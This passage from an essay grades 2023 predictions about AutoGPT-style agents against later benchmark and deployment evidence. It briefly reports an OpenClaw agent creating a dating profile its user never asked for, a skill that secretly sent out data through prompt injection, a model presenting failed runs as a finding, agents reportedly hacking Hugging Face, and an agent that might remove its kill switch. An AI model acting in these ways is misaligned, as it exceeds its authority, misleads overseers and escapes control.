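| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65% |
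| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 74% |

This is some of the best evidence that the model was the main limit. The success rate more than tripled in a year with almost the simplest possible scaffold. A better scaffold did help the weaker model. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that an earlier version of GPT-4o scored 33% on the same set in a more specialised program, but later models scored far higher without one. The solutions to these problems are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training, which could account for part of the increase.

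### When only the scaffold changed

Scaffolds could still make a big difference in 2025. CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published computational research. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, a scaffold written for the benchmark. In December 2025 Kapoor reported that the same model scored 78% with Claude Code. Correcting grading mistakes then raised the Claude Code score to 95%.

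People in 2023 hoped for results like this gain of 36 percentage points without any change to the weights. CORE-Agent dated from 2024, so it may have suited older models and hindered a newer one. Anyone who had tested Opus 4.5 only in that scaffold would have seriously underestimated it. This is an example of an agent overhang, although Opus 4.5 was already a very capable agent in other simple loops.

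METR found a smaller effect by accident when it moved its tests to different software in January 2026. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. Both models had significantly higher success rates with the old software, and METR concluded that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. On the larger set of tasks, each model's horizon was almost the same with the old and new software.

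A single line in a prompt can also matter, as it did for GPT-4 on WebArena. AssistantBench, which tests agents on web errands, tells them not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction made Claude Opus 4.1 and some other models less accurate, because they sometimes withheld the right answer after finding enough information to give it. In most of the leaderboard's comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer also lowered its accuracy.

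### What changed in the models

The models that did well in simple loops differed from the GPT-4 of spring 2023 in several ways. Context windows grew from 8,192 tokens in the standard GPT-4 to about a million in GPT-4.1. Models got built-in tool calling and could read images, including screenshots, charts and scanned documents. Developers also began training them with reinforcement learning on long reasoning and multi-step tasks.

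METR's series gives some idea of how much the first three changes contributed. GPT-4 Turbo had built-in tool calling and a window of 128,000 tokens, four times as long as that of the GPT-4 version METR tested. GPT-4o had both and could read images. Yet their horizons on the new tasks were 3.6 and 5 minutes, compared with 3.5 for the original GPT-4. The confidence intervals are wide, and METR's tasks mostly involve code and text, so this is weak evidence about images. A long window is probably necessary for a task that takes many hours, because the agent has to remember what it has tried, but long windows and tool calling were clearly not enough.

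The evidence for reinforcement learning is stronger. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of response that led to correct answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this training raised its base model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The company had not first shown the model any worked examples of long reasoning.

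Developers can train agents in a similar way. The model works in a loop with real tools, and its reward depends on whether the whole task succeeds, for example whether the repaired software passes its tests. Golubev and colleagues (2025) did this with an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. After initial training on successful runs, the model solved 20% of SWE-bench Verified, and reinforcement learning raised this to 39%. This gain of 19 percentage points came from training alone and was larger than the seven points SWE-agent's special commands had added for GPT-4 Turbo on a different selection of problems.

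The pattern of progress across subjects fits this explanation too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics. Both subjects suit reinforcement learning because a program can easily check the answers. Epoch did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

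Reasoning training can't be the only cause. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length before answering, solved nearly twice as many problems as GPT-4o in mini-SWE-agent. Better training data, larger models and ordinary fine-tuning on code probably contributed, but companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much each one mattered.

Agent training also makes it harder to compare newer models with GPT-4. A model that has practised thousands of tasks in a loop may plan and check its work without the instructions in AutoGPT's prompt, because training has rewarded this. The scaffold can then be very short. Changing the weights worked much better than changing only the scaffold, but the results with newer models don't show how good an agent GPT-4 could have become with the same training.

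Training can also make a model work better in one scaffold than in another. In METR's preliminary tests, GPT-5 did better in Triframe and Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. A simple loop might therefore suit one company's model better than another's, even if both are equally capable.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is probably the closest successor to AutoGPT in public attention. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it as Warelay in November 2025. He renamed it several times, once because of a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and it became OpenClaw in late January 2026. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, far more than AutoGPT had collected in three years. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a non-profit foundation now looks after the project.

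Like AutoGPT, OpenClaw is a free program that runs on the user's computer and calls a language model made by someone else, such as Claude, a GPT model or DeepSeek. The user sends it messages through a service such as Signal or Discord. OpenClaw can also call the model at set times to check whether anything needs doing.

The basic loop is much the same as AutoGPT's, but several things around it have changed:

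- OpenClaw works through a conversation instead of a list of goals set at the start, so the user can add missing facts or change the task.
- Besides its tools, it has "skills", folders with written instructions for particular jobs, which users can add and share.
- It keeps its notes mainly in ordinary text files that the model can read and edit.
- It uses models with built-in tool calling.

Except for tool calling, which depended on OpenAI, these features would not have been very hard to build in April 2023. The models are the bigger difference. Instructions in a skill are useful only if the model follows them reliably over many steps, and text files work as memory only if the model writes down the right things.

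Small businesses and freelancers have used OpenClaw to find sales leads, check websites and update customer records. In spring 2023, AutoGPT users showed off agents that looked for sales leads, but there were few signs that anyone relied on them. This suggests that agents became more useful, although nobody has run AutoGPT and OpenClaw on the same tasks with the same model, and reports of adoption don't show how often the agents succeed.

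Some reported problems come from OpenClaw doing more than its user wanted. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an agent to explore its abilities and connect to websites for agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on a dating site and was screening potential matches. Such mistakes can do serious harm because OpenClaw often has access to email, calendars and passwords. Cisco's security researchers tested a skill written by an outside developer and found that it secretly sent out data and used prompt injection. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw in government agencies and state-owned companies.

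### Real work and automatic grading

The largest gains are on tasks that a program can grade, and newer agents still do worse on work that requires judgment. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems with clear instructions, and it found that agents do worse on messier ones. Their performance also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, an improvement on models from a year earlier, which were clearly below it.

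Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stressed that this does not mean the models could do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

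In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This error was subtler than AutoGPT's invented successes because the experiment was real and only the interpretation was wrong. A person still had to know the subject well enough to catch it.

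*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

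"None on any task" slightly understates the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. The remaining tasks are still ordinary parts of an office job, and many are much shorter than the 27 hours at the top of METR's scale.

Companies' records of their own work also support this. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because the estimates are extrapolations, not METR's measurements,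 and the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

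## How the 2023 predictions fared, claim by claim

Agents improved so much between 2023 and 2026 that almost any hopeful forecast can look right if we ignore when and why they improved. The people excited about AutoGPT expected an elicitation jump, meaning a large, sudden and general gain from prompting, tools or scaffolding alone. We can reasonably say such a jump was near if scaffolding gave GPT-4 a large and general improvement, with its weights unchanged, by the end of September 2024, about 18 months after AutoGPT's release. That deadline is generous, because the boldest forecasts gave it a year.

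By this rule, the jump was not near. Voyager and Tree of Thoughts greatly improved the March 2023 version of GPT-4, but only in Minecraft and on puzzles, and AutoGPT hardly helped it on GAIA's more varied questions. The closest thing to a general jump was the GPT-4 Turbo system that answered 40% of GAIA's public questions in May 2024. A lenient judge might accept this, although GPT-4 Turbo had different weights from the model people were excited about in 2023, and GAIA questions require a short answer rather than a finished piece of work. On longer practical work, GPT-4o failed all 100 of OpenAI's replication trials.

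The table rates each forecast on direction (whether the predicted event happened at all by December 2026), timing, and mechanism (whether it happened for the reason the forecaster gave).

| Prediction | Direction | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd: loops will dramatically raise the effective intelligence of the model inside them | Partly right | Too early | Mostly wrong |
| Herd: an internet full of LLM bots within a year | Too vague | Probably too early | Too vague |
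| Palihapitiya: one-person teams with agents can rebuild major business software within a year | Unclear | Wrong | Unclear |
| Shapiro: AGI possible within 18 months | Not yet | Wrong | Too vague |
| Mowshowitz: agents severely limited in the short term | Right | Right | Partly right |
| Mowshowitz: loops are easy to fix | Partly right | Too early | Wrong |
| Mowshowitz: successful agents will be more bounded than AutoGPT | Right | Right | Partly right |
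| Mowshowitz: economic effects with GPT-4.5, or in about a year | Probably right | About right for the model, too early for the year | Right |
| Mowshowitz: much better agents with GPT-5 | Right | No date given | Right |
| Mowshowitz: prompt injection a major problem | Right | No date given | Right |
| Mowshowitz: agents nobody can shut down by the end of 2023 | No known case | Wrong | Does not apply |
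| Mowshowitz: a popular game world run by agents within a year | Early versions only | Wrong | Does not apply |
| Constantin: no dangerous agent in the 2020s | Right so far | Open until 2030 | Doubtful |
| ARC Evals: better agents through scaffolds, fine-tuning or larger models | Right | No date given | Right, but the shares are unclear |

### Herd's year

Herd's one-year prediction came due in April 2024. There is no clear threshold for an internet full of bots, and Herd probably didn't mean a flood of automated spam. But a bot that thinks something up and then does it online has to be able to use a website, and agents were bad at this at the start of 2024. *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* (2024), a question on the prediction market Manifold, described the agents of that January as "quite bad" at clicking, reading screenshots and interpreting the layout of web pages. The same month,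 another forecaster predicted that browser assistants would still not be useful enough to leave unsupervised for more than 30 seconds, and later marked this as correct in *Grading my 2024 AI predictions*. Forecasters may grade themselves leniently, but this prediction is consistent with GPT-4's 14% success rate on WebArena.

Herd revisited *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* about 20 months after writing it and thought progress had been "a bit slower" than expected, partly because chain-of-thought reasoning did not work as well by default as Herd had assumed. People rarely write down all their thinking, so ordinary training text contains too few examples of step-by-step reasoning for a model to learn the skill. Improving it took special training, as in o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

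The other reason was that agents struggled to read web pages without vision. Language models ought to be good at reading HTML, the code behind a web page, but on real pages it is apparently unclear, and developers lost time working around the failures by hand. Herd also noticed that people had been more eager to build better models than better agents.

The point about chain of thought implies that Herd was wrong about more than timing. Herd had expected the loop to supply the reflection and planning that the model lacked, but the special training changed the model's weights. Difficulty with web pages is less convincing as a main cause. GPT-4o could read images and did little better than GPT-4 on METR's tasks, though those are mostly code and text. Vision probably wouldn't have stopped GPT-4 from repeating searches on WebArena either. The Manifold question also suggests that agents that could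 see a screen were not yet good at using it. According to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), by the end of 2025 a supply chain of companies was building training environments to teach models to navigate a browser or write financial models in Excel.

In the same review, Herd also predicted that progress would speed up because large companies were turning to agents. This forecast did better than the old one. METR's time horizons then went from about an hour in February 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, though on different tasks.

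### Mowshowitz's list

AutoGPT's developers advertised on its website that it would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set", as The New Atlantis reported in 2023. Mowshowitz correctly predicted that it would stay severely limited for some time. Manifold's *Will AutoGPT-style AI Agents mostly work before the end of 2024?* (2024) said that AutoGPT and BabyAGI still went wrong on complex tasks and got stuck in loops, so most people preferred to use the models directly.

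He was less accurate about what would fix this. He thought loops were an easy problem, but they remained among the most common failures in tests later in 2023, and GPT-4o agents still repeated failed steps. The creator of the Manifold market credited reinforcement learning with getting models to prompt themselves without getting stuck.

The first successful agents were narrower than AutoGPT, as Mowshowitz had predicted. SWE-agent, for example, only worked on software. Around the end of 2024, the market's creator thought coding agents did much better on coding benchmarks than a single model call, but saw no widespread adoption of self-reflecting tools outside coding. By then AutoGPT's own developers had moved to workflows that users assemble from ready-made blocks. Mowshowitz also expected these agents to choose mostly from a pool of known tricks. That prediction has held up less well, since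 mini-SWE-agent gets high scores with newer models using only a Linux command line. He thought many agents would know when to stop and ask a person for help. Agents did start asking, though GPT-4o sometimes asked for confirmation it already had.

His best forecast was that agents would be much more robust with GPT-5. On METR's larger set of tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was about 60 times GPT-4's. His economic forecast is harder to judge because he didn't say how large an effect had to be to count as important. His timing of about a year pointed to April 2024, which was too early. But he had roughly the right level of model in mind, since OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the same month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour.

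Prompt injection did become a serious problem, as Cisco's test of an OpenClaw skill showed. Mowshowitz made the stronger prediction that anyone who carelessly gave an agent free internet access or let it read their email would very probably regret it. That may be true, but a security test of one skill doesn't measure how often users are harmed.

No known agent had become impossible to control or shut down by the end of 2023. ARC Evals' agents that year were far from that level, and OpenAI could still cut off any agent built on GPT-4. In April, one reader of his forecasts wrote a kill switch for Auto-GPT, and another replied that the longer-term challenge was an agent that would notice the switch and remove it. A note on *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked the website Hugging Face in the summer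 of 2026. The break-in doesn't show that nobody could switch the agents off, and it happened two and a half years after his deadline.

He was also too optimistic about games. He expected a popular and fun online world, with most of its characters run by language models, within the year, and many more in 2024. He thought such worlds would become the best-known use of virtual reality and make it much more popular. Researchers built early versions quickly, but none seems to have become a hit in that time, and they did not make virtual reality much more popular. He was more accurate in thinking that games would be a good way to study agents. By 2026 researchers were having agents run simulated vending machines. They were also testing agents outside simulations, in an "AI Village" that organises live events and in a real café and shop with AI managers.

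### AGI dates and Constantin's denial

Shapiro's 18 months ended around the autumn of 2024, when GPT-4o's time horizon was only a few minutes. Even in late 2026, the leading models did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Palihapitiya's year ended in April 2024. At about that time, SWE-agent still failed to fix most problems in existing software, a much easier job than rebuilding a company's whole product.

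Constantin's forecast is still open. No AI system is known to have pursued its own goals in a way that people could not stop, so she has been right so far. The Hugging Face break-in is a warning sign but falls well short of what she described.

Her reasons have held up less well than her conclusion, and she later withdrew much of the argument. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Why I am not an AI doomer*, she expected the dangerous kind of advance to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" rather than from the many engineers making quick, incremental progress on neural networks. Since 2024, agents have improved largely through those engineers' work on reinforcement learning at large companies.

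One commenter objected at the time that investment in AI would grow massively, and that top researchers would work on questions like Constantin's over the next 15 years. The commenter also thought AI systems could learn about cause and effect by practising in video games, where they can act and see what happens. Training agents in loops with real tools gives them similar practice, but it doesn't prove that they have the causal understanding Constantin thought necessary, or that they could keep a goal when their way of representing the world changes. Benchmarks like SWE-bench don't test either directly.

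Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimate of about a 1% risk can't be scored, because it depends on somebody building AGI. But one of its premises looks weaker than it did, because developers now commonly train agents with rewards as well as giving them goals in words.

### ARC Evals' three routes

Kinniment and colleagues did not rank their three routes to better agents, which were scaffolding, fine-tuning and larger models. Scaffolding clearly helped, as SWE-agent showed. Fine-tuning probably helped more in the long run, if it includes reinforcement learning. How much larger models contributed is hard to estimate, because companies say little about their models' sizes.

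The evaluators were more cautious about predicting the pace. For example, they thought repetitive loops were unlikely to improve predictably as models grew. Later, as METR, the same organisation found that time horizons grew at a fairly steady exponential rate. That trend follows release dates, not model size, so it doesn't contradict what they wrote, but it made progress easier to forecast than they had reason to expect in 2023.

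They also warned that their tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, meaning models with roughly 100 times as much effective computing power. GPT-4o failed OpenAI's replication tests a year later, but OpenAI has not said whether the model was that large a step, so the result is weak evidence about whether the warning was needed.

### The markets

The Metaculus forecasters who gave self-improving agents a 1% chance were right, but users of the site were less accurate about harm. In May and June 2023, 43 of them answered *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), which asked about the first use of such a system to do significant real-world harm. Their median date was 5 May 2024, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2023 to January 2025. The question was still unresolved in November 2025, which suggests that most of them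 expected such harm too soon, though it doesn't prove that none had occurred, because somebody has to decide what counts as significant.

The Manifold market was closer to testing what people had hoped for from AutoGPT. The market's creator would judge subjectively whether agents mostly worked, and had in mind tasks like summarising the current state of an industry after several rounds of web searches. In September 2024, traders using play money gave this a 20% chance, and later 17%. Around the end of the year, the creator was leaning towards resolving the market at 50% or 75%, because models such as o1 seemed able to improve their work through reasoning and self-reflection.

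A trader disagreed, arguing that o1 is a model rather than an agent because it thinks for a while and then produces one answer. In a loop like AutoGPT's, o1 worked better than older models but still lost track of the task and couldn't really evaluate its own work. The trader's team had also tried Devin, a commercial coding agent, and not found it useful.

Even a full "Yes" would have been awkward for people who expected the gain to come from scaffolds, because the creator credited the "Bitter Lesson". This is the AI researcher Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation tend to beat methods based on human design. On this view, people had tried to write a good prompt for every situation, but training the model to prompt itself worked better.

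### Right about the design, but two years early?

An optimist from 2023 could reply that the design was right and the prediction was just too early. OpenClaw runs much the same loop as AutoGPT and also keeps notes in files. Herd had written that ChaosGPT would get smarter with every improvement to the model as well as to the program around it. Reasoning-trained models also plan, look for mistakes and try again in their written reasoning, as AutoGPT's prompt instructed its model to do.

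This is a good defence of the general idea that language models could become agents, but a weaker one of the forecast that AutoGPT inspired. The basic loop was already in ReAct in 2022, and simple loops now do well without AutoGPT's self-criticism field or its search through old memories. Training made the biggest difference, and the people building scaffolds could not train GPT-4. The forecast was also two years early, which is a large error for a one-year deadline. Being right about the design would have been little comfort to someone who spent 2023 building an AutoGPT business in the belief that GPT-4 would soon be able to run it.

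### Did people put too little work into scaffolds?

Herd's remark that people preferred building models to building agents suggests another defence, that perhaps GPT-4 could have done much more but developers moved on before anyone found out. Some evidence supports this. Scores on GAIA were still rising in spring 2024, and by then most of the work used newer models. Claude Opus 4.5's later jump on CORE-Bench Hard also shows that a poor scaffold can hide a lot of a model's ability.

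GPT-4 got plenty of attention from AutoGPT's developers and investors and from academic groups, though much of their effort may have gone into easy demonstrations. But OpenAI had the skill and a reason to get the best out of GPT-4o when it tested the model for dangerous abilities, and GPT-4o still never succeeded on the replication tasks.

A better test would put the March 2023 version of GPT-4 into a scaffold that experienced developers designed for it using everything they know now. METR used its own general-purpose scaffolds for its 2026 estimate of GPT-4, so that estimate doesn't settle the question. If GPT-4 did much better in a scaffold designed for it, this would show that there had been an agent overhang. The forecasts would still be wrong, because they were about what would happen and so included a guess about how much work people would do.

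### The sceptics after 2023

The sceptics later had a similar problem. They were right in 2023 that GPT-4 was too weak to be an autonomous agent, but that was no reason to expect the next models to be too weak as well. One participant in the online discussion that spring argued that any real ability in the model should show even in a crude loop, which was roughly right about GPT-4. By the same reasoning, the success of newer models in very simple loops is evidence that they have the ability.

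Karpathy's forecasts show how quickly a cautious view could go out of date. In June 2023 he compared agents to self-driving cars, which implied a wait of about a decade. In October 2025, according to Wiblin (2026), he called agents slop and thought they needed another decade. The next month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of more than five hours. Wiblin uses Karpathy as an example of how completely opinion changed in 2026. However, the decade from 2023 is not over, and an agent as reliable as a good employee may still be some way off.

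Metaculus users may have made the same mistake about security. In November 2025, their median date for an AI gaining unauthorised access to systems outside its designated environment was June 2029. If the Hugging Face break-in meets that question's terms, their median was about three years too late. The 2023 forecasters, by contrast, had apparently expected harm too early.

Sceptics still have some evidence on their side. *Thoughts on AI progress* argues that if models were close to learning as people do, there would be little point in training them beforehand to use a browser or Excel, because they could soon learn on the job. For this reason it is moderately pessimistic about the short term, though it is very optimistic about the long term. But companies may train models in these skills simply because it is profitable now, so this is only weak evidence about what comes next. Models also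 still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and Wiblin counts the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.
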